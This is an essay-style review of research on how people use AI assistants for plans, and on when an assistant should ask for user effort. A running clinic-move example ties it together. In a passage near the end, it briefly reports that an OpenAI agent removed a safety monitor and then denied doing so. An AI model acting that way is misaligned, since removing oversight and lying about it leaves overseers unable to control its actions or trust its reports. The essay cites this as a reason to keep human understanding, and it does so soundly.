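The cover-letter result applies to a different part of the job. The manager could learn from a good plan that each step should have a date and that a move needs a permit, and use both in her next plan. She couldn't learn why the vaccines have to wait for the refrigerators unless the assistant gave its reasons. None of these experiments tested a plan with reasons, so it is unclear whether reading the reasons would be enough or whether she would have to work some of them out herself.

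## What chat logs and interviews show about assistants in use

In most experiments, researchers choose the task and participants complete it, but people doing their own work decide what to ask an assistant, how closely to read the answer and when to stop. Chat logs and interviews record some of these decisions. They can show how often people do things that seemed useful in the experiments, such as asking for the reasons behind a step or checking a claim against its source. They rarely include a test, so they can't show how much anyone understood afterwards.

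### More instructions and fewer questions

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in January 2026. Each had several exchanges. An AI model read each conversation and recorded which of 11 things the user did, such as stating a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an "artifact", Anthropic's term for a document, code, an app or something similar.

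| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Made their goal clear | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the result over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

With this many conversations, the margin of error is at most about 3 points, so none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. The clinic manager would fit the pattern if she had asked for a table of twelve dated steps and never asked why the refrigerators came fifth.

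The drop in questioning is more surprising because refining increased. Across the whole sample, people who refined the result were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who did not. That link is partly automatic, because questioning an answer also continues the conversation. Still, people who got artifacts refined them more and questioned them less, so much of their refining probably involved other changes, such as adjusting the layout or adding a column.

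### Whether polish is the reason

Anthropic suggests that people may see no need to question work that looks finished. It adds that artifacts may come from tasks where accuracy matters less than appearance or function, such as designing a web page, or that people may check them outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The manager could have printed her plan and gone through it with the head nurse for an hour without any record of it in the log.

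The extra instructions could also explain part of the gap. If a user has already stated her goal and supplied examples, there is less context for Claude to miss, so she has less to point out.

A larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the explanation based on the type of task. It analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude's website from April and May 2026. Claude did the task alone or with minimal human input in 18% of all the conversations, but in 59% of those about making slide decks, 53% of those about converting documents to another format and 43% of those about making spreadsheets. Shao and colleagues point out that mistakes in work like this are easy to catch and correct. If so, people would have good reason to ask fewer questions even if the output looked rough.

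To test whether polish affects how many mistakes people catch, researchers would have to randomly assign them a polished or rough version of the same content. Chat logs can't replace that experiment, because the people who get a polished document are those who asked for a document, and they may differ from other users.

Interviews suggest that people often judge an assistant's work by how it looks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they stayed involved but mainly checked surface signs, such as whether the agent had finished, the output seemed plausible or an app ran. One person asked an agent to build something, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code. Some people did this deliberately when the work mattered little, while others did not notice they were doing it. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly".

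Several people didn't realise they had stopped checking properly until they got an output they didn't expect. An app that runs is at least some evidence that the code works, but the manager can't run a plan, so she has little to judge it by besides its appearance.

### Failures that users never mention

A smooth conversation is weak evidence that the answer was good. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof call a failure visible if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the AI or repeating the request. A failure is invisible if the output was wrong or inadequate but the user did not react, or even thanked the AI.

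One of their types, which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) also uses, is the "silent mismatch", in which the AI works towards a different goal from the user's, and the answer is plausible enough that neither raises the problem. This could easily happen with the clinic. The manager might want to keep vaccinating throughout the move while the assistant plans for the earliest reopening date, and the twelve steps would look sensible for either purpose. The log would show a short, polite exchange, which a company that counted complaints or corrections would record as a success.

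An AI model that searches logs for invisible failures might detect the mismatch if the manager had mentioned vaccinations. It could not detect that the refrigerators were out of stock, because that information is not in the conversation.

### Obstacles that nobody planned

Shao and colleagues also studied friction, which they define as anything in a conversation that impedes or slows a user's progress towards a goal. This includes misunderstandings, wrong answers, vague requests and repeated rounds of clarification. These obstacles were unintended, whereas the experiments deliberately added delays, word minimums and required questions, so the two kinds of friction need separate names and separate evidence.

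An AI model found at least one obstacle in 49.7% of the conversations. It traced 19.4% of these cases to the user, mostly to requests that left out too much, and 38.6% to Claude, mostly to things it could not do. In the other 42.0%, the user and Claude together made things worse, typically because the user gave too little detail and Claude guessed wrong. The manager could easily run into this problem because she wrote only a few sentences about her move.

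The model then classified each obstacle as productive if it led to clarification, refinement, deeper understanding or better output, and as unproductive if it led to confusion, wasted effort or delay. Other cases were mixed. People tried to overcome the obstacle in 78.7% of the conversations that had one. The outcome was productive in 81.5% of conversations where people challenged Claude's reasoning and in 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. Rewording a request without changing its substance was one of the less successful methods.

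These figures don't provide much support for adding friction on purpose, partly because "productive" covers better output as well as deeper understanding. Suppose the manager tells the assistant that the landlord will extend the lease by only a week, and it corrects the dates. That would count as productive whether or not she saw how the lease affected the other steps.

The label also doesn't show what would have happened without the obstacle. If Claude misreads a request and the user corrects it, the obstacle has led to clarification, but she might have been just as well off if Claude had understood her immediately. And people who challenge an AI's reasoning probably know more about the subject than people who reword their request, and that knowledge would give them better results anyway.

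Unplanned obstacles also usually give the user information. When the manager notices a wrong date, she learns that this plan has a problem and where it is. A required question appears whether or not there is a problem, so she has to look for one herself. The experiments on forcing questions are better evidence about the effects of required questions.

Shao and colleagues report that productive obstacles were concentrated in high-stakes, non-routine work. In a third of topics, obstacles were both common and often productive, and those topics contained 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. But topics differ in size, so it is more useful to compare the 40.8% with those topics' share of all conversations. If they also contained about 40% of conversations, high-stakes tasks would not be over-represented.

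The labels may be unreliable. To check them, the researchers labelled ten public chatbot conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with an AI model's. The two sets agreed 56% of the time at first, so the researchers revised the model's instructions until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. Because the instructions were adjusted to fit only ten examples per question, accuracy on a quarter of a million new conversations could be much lower. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking this by reading the Claude conversations.

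### What people do when more depends on the answer

Encouragingly, people in the same logs gave more precise instructions and had longer conversations with Claude as the stakes rose, averaging 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks and 6.5 for trivial ones. They used its answer unchanged in 21% of trivial tasks and 13% of high-stakes ones.

In the high-stakes group, 21% of people mainly asked for explanations or further detail, compared with 11% in the group with the next-highest stakes. In their results, Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine the answer most closely when it matters most. But in their conclusion, they worry that the high-stakes group also adapted and criticised the answer less than the group below, which could weaken oversight.

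The increase in questions seems good for understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two programmers who had an assistant write their code and then asked about it got the highest quiz scores, though two people are very little evidence. If the manager asks why the vaccines move in the third week, she may learn about the refrigerators from the answer. But we can't tell from the logs whether people understood the explanations they asked for.

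### What an approval rate measures

Agents that wait for someone to click "approve" before going ahead produce another kind of record. Atlassian, which makes project management software, tested such a system, called HULA, on its own engineers in 2024 (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, 2024). An engineer chose an issue (a description of a bug or a feature), and HULA listed the files to change and wrote a plan for changing them. The engineer could edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA wrote the code once the engineer approved it.

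Engineers approved 82% of the plans, which sounds like strong support. What happened to the work afterwards makes it less impressive.

| Stage | Issues | Share of all issues |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asked for a plan | 663 | 100% |
| HULA produced one | 527 | 79% |
| The engineer approved it | 433 | 65% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 57% |
| The engineer submitted the code for review | 95 | 14% |
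| The code became part of the product | 56 | 8% |

About one in eight approved plans led to code the company kept. In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue accurately. The rest did not all disagree, since they could also choose a neutral answer.

The later losses show how little an engineer's approval of a plan meant. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a plan as approved when the engineer went on to the coding stage, whether she had studied it for half an hour, rewritten it or barely looked at it. An engineer with doubts could sensibly approve a plan just to see the code, because it would arrive soon and colleagues would review it before anyone used it. The losses don't show that the approved plans were bad, since HULA ran on GPT-4, which could easily turn a good plan into bad code.

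A high approval rate could mean that the plans are good, that people have stopped reading them, or that approving a bad one does no harm. *Waypoint* cites research in which people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents approved more of it over time and commented on it less. They may have come to trust the agents with good reason, or they may have grown tired of checking.

### Why programmers skim plans

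For *Waypoint*, Ludwig Felder and colleagues asked ten people who use coding agents how they review plans. Six skimmed the plan, set a short time limit or accepted it with little scrutiny. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another would read no more than a page before accepting. A third had confirmed so many agents' requests that the response had become "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

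Five of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. This is sensible much of the time. If a program is easy to change back, a programmer may learn more from seeing it run than from studying a description of it. But one person said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes when the software went live.

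The manager can undo some steps of the clinic move, such as switching the phone lines, but she may not be able to undo others, such as giving notice on the lease. A numbered list makes all twelve steps look equally reversible, and a reviewing habit that works for the phones could lead to serious mistakes on the steps she can't undo.

Careful reading also has limits. The people interviewed often checked whether the agent had understood their request, and paid less attention to whether its proposal would work. One plan relied on a connection that the company's network did not allow, because the agent had overlooked a rule deep in another team's documentation. Another person mentioned constraints that existed only "in someone's head". The refrigerator supplier's stock is a constraint of this kind, and the manager's plan could at least have included a note that nobody had checked it.

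Reading a supplied plan apparently gave one programmer in the interviews some understanding of the agent's work. This programmer barely reviewed the finished code, because the plan had already shown which parts were worth inspecting. All ten interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the proportions who skim may differ elsewhere.

### A plan that lists its own assumptions

Felder and colleagues then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that makes an agent write a different kind of plan. In it, the agent states what it could not inspect and lists each important assumption with either the evidence for it or what would go wrong if it were false. The agent also gives its reasons for major decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and it hides technical detail until the reader asks for it. The manager's list left out assumptions and rejected options, among other things.

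Sixteen people, most with five years or less of professional experience, each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmarking program, one with Waypoint and the other with their coding agent's ordinary planning mode.

| | Ordinary planning mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
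| Requests about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Felt able to judge the assumptions (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Willing to let the agent go ahead (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

People made 83 requests and comments with Waypoint and 54 without it, but they also spent over twice as long with it, so the change in content is more informative than the change in the total. Requests about evidence and behaviour rose from 24% to 42% of the total, so people were putting more of their effort into the substance of the plan. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. However, seven of the 32 sessions contained no requests or comments.

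After each session, people answered three questions from memory to test their understanding. Their scores did not differ significantly between the two tools, and neither did their ratings of how well they knew what the plan would change and why. But when asked to compare the tools directly, 15 of the 16 people said Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

They may have been right, since a test with sixteen people and three questions could easily miss a real difference, and two of the questions were about the existing program. A question like "What would you change if this assumption were false?" would have better tested what Waypoint was meant to add. But a well-organised plan can also make people feel that they understand more. If that happened here, Waypoint made them readier to hand over the work without improving their understanding of it.

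The researchers then had the agents carry out all 32 plans, and the results gave some support for the extra confidence. The agents followed 31 of the 33 requests that people had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans. However, Waypoint also told the agents to check their work against the plan and record the evidence, and those instructions may explain the difference more than the review does.

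All 32 programs passed every test of the required features, as did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. For tasks of this size, someone who wanted only a feature that passed the tests needed neither kind of review. But the tests missed some things, and one program passed even though the agent had left out the web and mobile parts the plan called for.

### Making plans for one's own life

Programmers can test what an assistant gives them. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Ben Wang and Jiqun Liu watched 14 people use ChatGPT to make plans that take much longer to check, for goals such as losing weight, preparing to make a film or getting on better with a girlfriend. The participants ranged in age from 20 to over 80, and each talked through the planning in a session of about two hours.

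The plans helped most with getting started. One person said that dividing a big goal into small tasks "gave me a sense of control". Another got ideas for a social media campaign that they would never have thought of. Sometimes using ChatGPT also led people to think for themselves. One student began to consider why she felt anxious about her dissertation after reading that question in ChatGPT's reply.

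People noticed many places where a plan did not fit their lives. One plan for a Yellowstone trip scheduled activities for the evening even though the traveller was arriving at night. A person planning two weeks in Japan found the first answer too general and told ChatGPT to ask more detailed questions. In both cases, an obvious flaw led the person to add facts the plan had left out. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, people may get better plans but fewer reminders to add such facts, though nobody has tested this.

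Wang and Liu distinguish uncertainty about planning from uncertainty about carrying out the plan. ChatGPT reduced the first kind by supplying steps and options. It did less to reduce the second, such as whether a person will still be going to the gym in the fourth week or what happens if the money runs out. They argue that its constant encouragement made this problem worse by leaving people overconfident that their plans would work. Some participants noticed this themselves, and one said that ChatGPT would be "more believable" if it complimented people less.

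The argument is plausible, but the overconfidence is the researchers' interpretation. They did not ask people to estimate their chances of success before and after planning, or follow anyone to see which plans failed. Several participants were sceptical, checking facts elsewhere or doubting that a plan was realistic. Being asked by a researcher which parts felt uncertain may have encouraged this scepticism. People planning alone at home might question less.

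When she started, the manager was probably unsure both what to do next and whether the move would work. The twelve dated steps resolved the first uncertainty, and she may have felt that they resolved the second too.

### Who accepts a less convenient assistant

If finished-looking output discourages people from adding their own ideas, an assistant could make its output look less finished. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, tried this with six designers, who had seven minutes at a time to come up with products for students. The assistant first gave them complete answers. It then added designed friction by hiding every second word, later showing the words gradually, and finally replying only in cryptic metaphors.

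Four of the designers mostly found ways to use it. They picked out keywords from the broken text, thought of their own ideas while they waited and treated the metaphors as puzzles. One said, "It didn't give me the answer, so I had to make it." A labyrinth made another think of a maze, and then of a game app.

The other two resisted. One had copied the assistant's complete answers word for word and disliked every altered version, explaining, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on". From this, Kocaballi and colleagues describe a "seamlessness trap", in which the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it.

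This would be an important problem for anyone who builds thinking aids into an assistant, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one person. The second designer who resisted gave up at the metaphors, which always came last, so tiredness may have been part of the reason. Four of the six used AI regularly, and two of those four accepted the friction, so regular use did not predict resistance by itself.

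The study did not test whether the designer who copied answers needed friction, or measure whether her ideas were worse than the others' or whether she understood them less well. She valued speed and may have had good reason to prefer a whole sentence to half of one. A manager could reasonably refuse to read a clinic plan with every second word missing, and we could tell little from her refusal about how she would respond to a question about the refrigerators.

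## When an assistant should ask for effort and when it should just deliver

When the manager asks for a clinic plan, nobody yet knows whether the refrigerators will be late. The assistant can write the twelve steps immediately or ask her for something first. Developers largely decide in advance which it does, through the principles they train their models on and the special modes they build for students.

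### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document about how Claude should behave. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they do so in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has told Claude that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest.

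The manager never said she wanted to learn to plan moves, so by this standard Claude should give her the plan. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider why a user asks for something. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out any others it notices, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. By the same reasoning, Claude should tell the manager that nobody has confirmed the delivery date in step five.

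OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That could be a reason to have the manager think about her plan. But OpenAI calls a different value, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach, and she intended to get a plan.

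Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it wants the model to consider how a user might respond to a consequence she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately, such as before sending an angry email. The model can raise such points, but it should not act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. So it could warn the manager that a late refrigerator would upset the schedule, but it should not withhold the plan because it expects her to be grateful later.

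Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The clinic is a difficult case because the right reply depends on how likely the plan is to fail and how much she could do about it. Both documents also describe aims, which OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully meet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A company selling planning software could therefore have the same model ask five questions before every plan or ask none at all.

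### Modes for people who want to learn

OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini the following month. Both were designed to lead students through a problem with questions, hints and short quizzes instead of answering straight away. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to other users that August. The version in Claude Code, its coding tool, writes most of a program and leaves marked gaps for the user to fill.

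Those gaps resemble the partly completed examples that teachers use. For the clinic move, an assistant could likewise supply ten steps with reasons and ask the manager where the inspection and the vaccine transfer belong.

GPT Tutor, from the Turkish school experiment, is similar in design to learning modes such as ChatGPT's study mode. Its results are only modest evidence for these modes, because it mostly prevented harm and did not improve on a textbook. The students also could not switch to the other chatbot, whereas a ChatGPT user can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation, and the chess experiment showed how hard it can be to resist an easier option.

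The manager would probably never turn on a learning mode. She has never moved a clinic, but she does not think of herself as a student, and a long series of questions designed for homework would suit her badly with the movers due on Monday.

### The case for friction

Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, think that AI can remove valuable effort from work as well as school. They use "friction" to mean any difficulty people experience while pursuing a goal, whether or not a designer put it there. In their view, a moderate amount helps people learn, makes their work feel meaningful and keeps them willing to work hard. With a chatbot, someone can go from having an idea to judging a finished text with little effort in between. They worry about a vicious cycle in which people who make less effort lose the motivation to make any, and so depend on AI even more.

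Their argument about learning relies on research on desirable difficulties and on *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which is weak evidence. The experiments with school maths and programming would have supported it better. The cover-letter experiments count against any general version of the argument, because participants learned more from reading a good example than from practising alone.

Zohar and colleagues cite research in which people found their own prose more meaningful than prose ChatGPT had helped them write. They also wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the more polished version. Even pointless tasks seemed more purposeful to people when researchers made them harder. People who design assistants therefore can't judge whether effort was useful by how meaningful users found it, since the manager might feel prouder of her twelve steps after just retyping them.

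Zohar and colleagues accept that too much friction overwhelms people, and they describe the relationship as an inverted U. The research they cite for this shape is about effort and meaning. Their diagram extends the curve to learning and motivation, but it isn't based on data. The diagram also shows friction as a single quantity, whereas the memory experiments suggest that the kind of effort matters more than the amount.

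They also consider whether their argument would count equally against washing machines and spellcheckers, which save effort too. One reply is that AI takes over intellectual work, while earlier machines took over physical or clerical work. This is only partly convincing, because calculators and search engines also took over some intellectual work. Their better reply is that a washing machine removes effort that taught people little, whereas a chatbot can remove useful and useless effort together. For the clinic, that means letting the assistant format the schedule and look up the permit rules, while the manager still thinks about what must keep running during the move.

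In an interview summarised in Developments Today's *The Friction We Need*, Zohar said she would prefer an assistant that follows "a process model", which helps people think about a problem and teaches them along the way.

Developers may not be able to rely on users to ask for exercises that would help them understand their plans. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* argues that fluent answers feel correct and complete, so learners skip planning and checking and may take the ease as a sign of their own competence. Someone who feels that she already understands her plan has no reason to ask for an exercise about it. But if the assistant suggests one, it may be interfering in a decision that belongs to her.

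### Making people think for their own good

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. A manager who asks for a plan and gets a writing exercise can fairly call that paternalistic. She knows how busy she is and what else needs her attention, and the assistant mostly does not. Askell and colleagues describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and they warn Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

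The complaint applies mainly to compulsory exercises. If the assistant refuses to show a plan until she has drafted her own, it overrides her request. If it gives her the plan with a question beside step five, she can ignore the question and lose only a few seconds. But because people can easily skip optional exercises, a design that avoids paternalism may also do less good.

A bad plan would also hurt the manager's patients, who would miss their appointments if the vaccines spoiled. A question that protects them is no more paternalistic than a surgical checklist, which exists for the patient's benefit rather than the surgeon's.

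It is hard to judge what she would endorse on reflection, because her opinion afterwards depends partly on luck. After the supplier's call, she would probably wish the assistant had made her think about the refrigerators, but if they had arrived on time, she might be glad it had not wasted her morning. The assistant therefore has to go by what she could reasonably have wanted beforehand. It could also let her decide at the start of a project, when she might tell it to question her about anything she can't undo and handle the rest without asking. That would respect her choice and still give her some protection from her own impatience later.

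### People who already know, and people in a hurry

An expert loses time and learns nothing when an assistant asks them questions meant for beginners. Zohar and colleagues largely concede this. They think people later in life or in their careers, who have already learned to persevere and learn from failure, can use AI to save time, while younger people risk missing the experiences that build those abilities.

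But career stage is a poor guide to who needs to think through a particular plan. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, even the most experienced programmers learned less about an unfamiliar library when they had AI. The manager may be fifteen years into her career and still not know that a new site needs an inspection. An assistant would do better to ask whether she has moved a clinic before, or to notice that her request already mentions the lease, the inspection and the cold storage, since that detail is some evidence that she has done the thinking.

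Zhi and colleagues' results gave no reason to make people work alone first when they have only ten minutes. The manager might have ten minutes before a meeting about the move but two weeks before she must give notice on the lease. The assistant could give her the plan for the meeting and leave its questions until the notice is due. Research on retrieval practice also supports waiting a while before asking them.

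### Users can choose an easier product

Even if a question helps users, they may not notice. UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* quotes Professor Gosline, who studies how people work with AI: "Even when friction improves their performance, they often don't recognise it". The office workers who used the Microsoft panels rated the assistant less helpful, and one designer in Kocaballi and colleagues' small study rejected every altered version. A company that trains its assistant on users' immediate preferences will tend to remove such features.

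The problem is older than chatbots. In *Explainable recommendation*, people making decisions with an AI disliked explanations that seemed to distract them from the task, and often suggested designs that would let them finish faster. They were unwilling to read the full explanation, although it might have helped them judge when to trust the AI.

The objection is weaker when someone other than the user buys the assistant. A clinic network that buys planning software for its managers loses money when a clinic reopens late, so it may want the software to ask about cold storage even if some managers find the question annoying. Schools have similar reasons to choose a tutor that doesn't simply give students the answer. But an individual paying for her own assistant can cancel it and easily switch to a competitor that asks nothing.

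People may stop thinking about an assistant's questions once they get used to them. Gosline says that people adapt quickly and that friction can fade into the background, so organisations have to keep changing it. It would be better for an assistant to ask rarely, and only when a particular plan contains something worth asking about.

### If the agent can repair the plan

The most serious objection is that the manager may soon not need to understand her plan. AI agents already finish long tasks without much supervision. An agent could check the supplier's stock every morning, learn of the delay before she does, rent a refrigerator and reschedule the movers. Most people don't understand how their bank routes a payment, and they are no worse off for it. If the agent can handle nearly everything that goes wrong, a lesson on dependencies prepares her for work she will not have to do.

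This objection is right about much of planning. The manager does not need to know why the phone company wants five days' notice if the agent can arrange it. As agents improve, users will probably need to understand less of a plan.

It probably won't disappear entirely, because only she knows some of what the agent needs to know. The agent can't learn from the supplier's website whether she would rather reopen late or stop vaccinating for a week. She may not know herself until the two goals conflict. An agent that repairs the plan without asking her will have to pick one, and it could end up meeting a reopening date that she would gladly have given up.

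She also knows things that nobody has written down. The landlord mentioned that he would extend the lease by only a week, and the one nurse trained to pack vaccines is away on the 12th. An agent could ask for facts like these, and she could answer without understanding the whole schedule. But it can't ask about everything, and she is more likely to mention the nurse's holiday if she knows that the vaccines move that week.

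The manager is also responsible for the plan. If the clinic stays closed for a month, the board will ask the manager to explain, and "the agent arranged it" is a poor answer. *Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) shows one way to take responsibility for work that AI has largely drafted. Fourie, an economist, used several AI models to survey the literature, derive results and write, then checked the cited claims against their sources, verified the formal results and accepted responsibility for any errors. This suggests that people can take responsibility for work without having written the first draft themselves.

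However, people can be responsible for something without understanding all of it. A hospital director is responsible for surgeries she could not perform, but she needs to know who checked what and which decisions were hers. The clinic manager should at least know what she would give up by moving the reopening date and whether anyone has confirmed the delivery.

She also can't rely entirely on an agent's account of its own work. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent booking movers could do far less harm, but a manager who doesn't know what the plan should look like would struggle to notice a false report.

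In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that society must preserve individual agency. This is mainly an argument about superintelligence, and it does not imply that every manager should study her own schedule. Someone who delegates the phone lines to spend the afternoon with patients is also using her agency. She needs to keep the ability to direct the work, which for most plans takes much less understanding than carrying it out.

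### When the effort pays

Most of these objections concern how much the effort costs or how likely it is to be useful, so a simple test can combine them. Effort pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the user must later act on her own understanding, *d* is how much the effort raises her chance of coping in that case, *L* is the loss she avoids by coping, and *c* is what she loses by making the effort. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars.

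These figures for the clinic are invented. Suppose that working out which steps depend on the refrigerators takes the manager 12 minutes and raises her chance of coping with a problem from 50% to 70%. Coping saves her 240 minutes of phone calls and rescheduling. Then *d* × *L* is 0.2 × 240, or 48 minutes, and *p* must exceed 12/48, or 0.25.

Suppose 100 managers do the exercise, which takes 1,200 minutes in total. If 25 of them later have to deal with a problem themselves, the exercise enables five more of them to cope. Each of those five saves 240 minutes, so the time saved equals the time spent. The exercise therefore saves time overall only if more than 25 of the managers face such a problem.

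The next table changes one or two of the invented figures at a time.

| Situation | *c* (minutes) | *d* | *L* (minutes) | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic exercise | 12 | 0.20 | 240 | 0.25 |
| She has already moved two clinics | 12 | 0.05 | 240 | 1 (never pays) |
| She is so busy that each minute costs her triple | 36 | 0.20 | 240 | 0.75 |
| A mistake would be easy to undo | 12 | 0.20 | 40 | 1.5 (never pays) |
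| A mistake would spoil the vaccines | 12 | 0.20 | 2,400 | 0.025 |
| One short question instead of the exercise | 1 | 0.05 | 240 | 0.08 |

The expert gains nothing from the exercise, even if a problem is certain. A complete newcomer could also have a low *d* if she knows too little to work out the dependencies. The loss matters most when the user can't undo a step, so an assistant that doesn't know how experienced she is could still reasonably ask about the vaccines but not about the phones.

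A better agent lowers *p*. If it can repair most problems and *p* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the one-minute question is still worthwhile but the 12-minute exercise is not. The question is the better choice whenever *p* is below about 0.31, because everyone has to spend 12 minutes on the exercise, and its larger savings come only in a crisis.

A designer has to allow for people who do not cooperate. Suppose that 30 of the 100 managers do the exercise properly and the other 70 spend a minute typing something to get past it. Together they spend 430 minutes, and *p* must exceed 0.30. If ten of those 70 are annoyed enough to stop using the assistant, and each loses an hour that it would have saved her, *p* must exceed 0.72. Even a few people leaving can therefore outweigh the benefit, which is a good reason to make the exercise optional.

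The test leaves out the satisfaction that Zohar and colleagues care about, as well as any problems that planning prevents. Thinking about the refrigerators might lead the manager to phone the supplier and prevent the problem, which is a benefit even if she never has to repair the plan. The test also leaves out later moves. If she expects to move two more clinics with the same risks and will remember everything she has learned, the benefit triples and the threshold falls to about 0.08.

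The main difficulty is that nobody has good figures for *d*. The experiments measured quiz scores, recall and ratings, and we don't know how much a higher quiz score improves the chance of rescuing a clinic move. The test is therefore more useful for comparing requests than for calculating a precise answer. A designer who can't say what problem an exercise would help with, or how, should probably leave the exercise out.

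### Three replies to the manager

The assistant could give the manager a full plan with twelve dated steps. This is the right reply if she has moved clinics before, needs something for a meeting in ten minutes or is planning something she can easily change. There is good evidence for it when the aim is a result. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, people who chose to write their own plan instead of using the AI's were slower and less accurate. Health psychologists found that supplied if-then plans worked about as well as self-written ones, so the assistant should add a line on what to do if the refrigerators are late. It could also give a reason for each dependency, as a good worked example does. The weakness is that a plan can look complete while relying on a delivery date that nobody has checked.

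Another possibility is to **ask two questions and then write the plan**. The assistant might ask, "Which matters more, reopening by a fixed date or vaccinating throughout the move?" and "Which dates have the landlord and the refrigerator supplier confirmed?" Only she can decide the first, and she might have to call them to answer the second. Her answers also make the assistant less likely to misunderstand the task. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned of such misunderstandings, as when a user asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and it deletes things she wanted to keep. In the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, many obstacles arose because the user gave too little detail and Claude guessed wrong.

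Questions can save her time even if she learns nothing from them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that answering both questions takes two minutes, that the assistant would otherwise guess her goal wrong one time in five, and that a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes of her time. The questions then save her six minutes on average, or four after subtracting the time she spends answering. The assistant should not ask a question if any answer would lead to the same plan, or if it could look the answer up.

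The evidence that two questions improve understanding is weaker. The Microsoft panels helped people remember their topic, but the researchers did not test the questions about goals separately. In Su and colleagues' experiment, having to state an argument first did not significantly increase people's frustration, but it did not make their later judgments more accurate either. Some people will still find any question irritating, so the manager should be able to skip both questions and get the plan.

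The assistant could also give her **a plan with its assumptions and open choices marked**. She would get all twelve steps immediately. Step five would include a note that the date assumes the refrigerators are in stock, which nobody has confirmed, and that the vaccines can't move without them. The lease step would offer a choice between giving notice now and paying for an extra month, with a warning that she can't take the notice back.

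Experiments on plans give this reply some direct support. Ghosh and colleagues got their best results by asking about assumptions, though these were not significantly better than the results with no question. Programmers using Waypoint asked for more evidence, but they took longer and scored no better on a short test of understanding. Ma and colleagues' participants almost never caught errors that required checking the evidence. A note that nobody has checked a date at least shows the manager where to look.

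The notes can only cover assumptions the assistant knows it has made. It may mark the delivery date but miss the nurse's holiday. The user may also skim the notes as she skimmed the steps, especially if there are thirty, so the assistant should mark only two or three assumptions, starting with any behind steps she can't undo.

For a manager who has said nothing about her experience or her deadline, this seems the best default. It takes little effort on her part, gives her what she asked for, and leaves her free to do the thinking or not. If her goal is unclear and clarifying it could change most of the steps, the assistant should ask that one question first. If she tells it to skip the notes next time, it should do so, but still mention an unconfirmed delivery before she gives notice on the lease.
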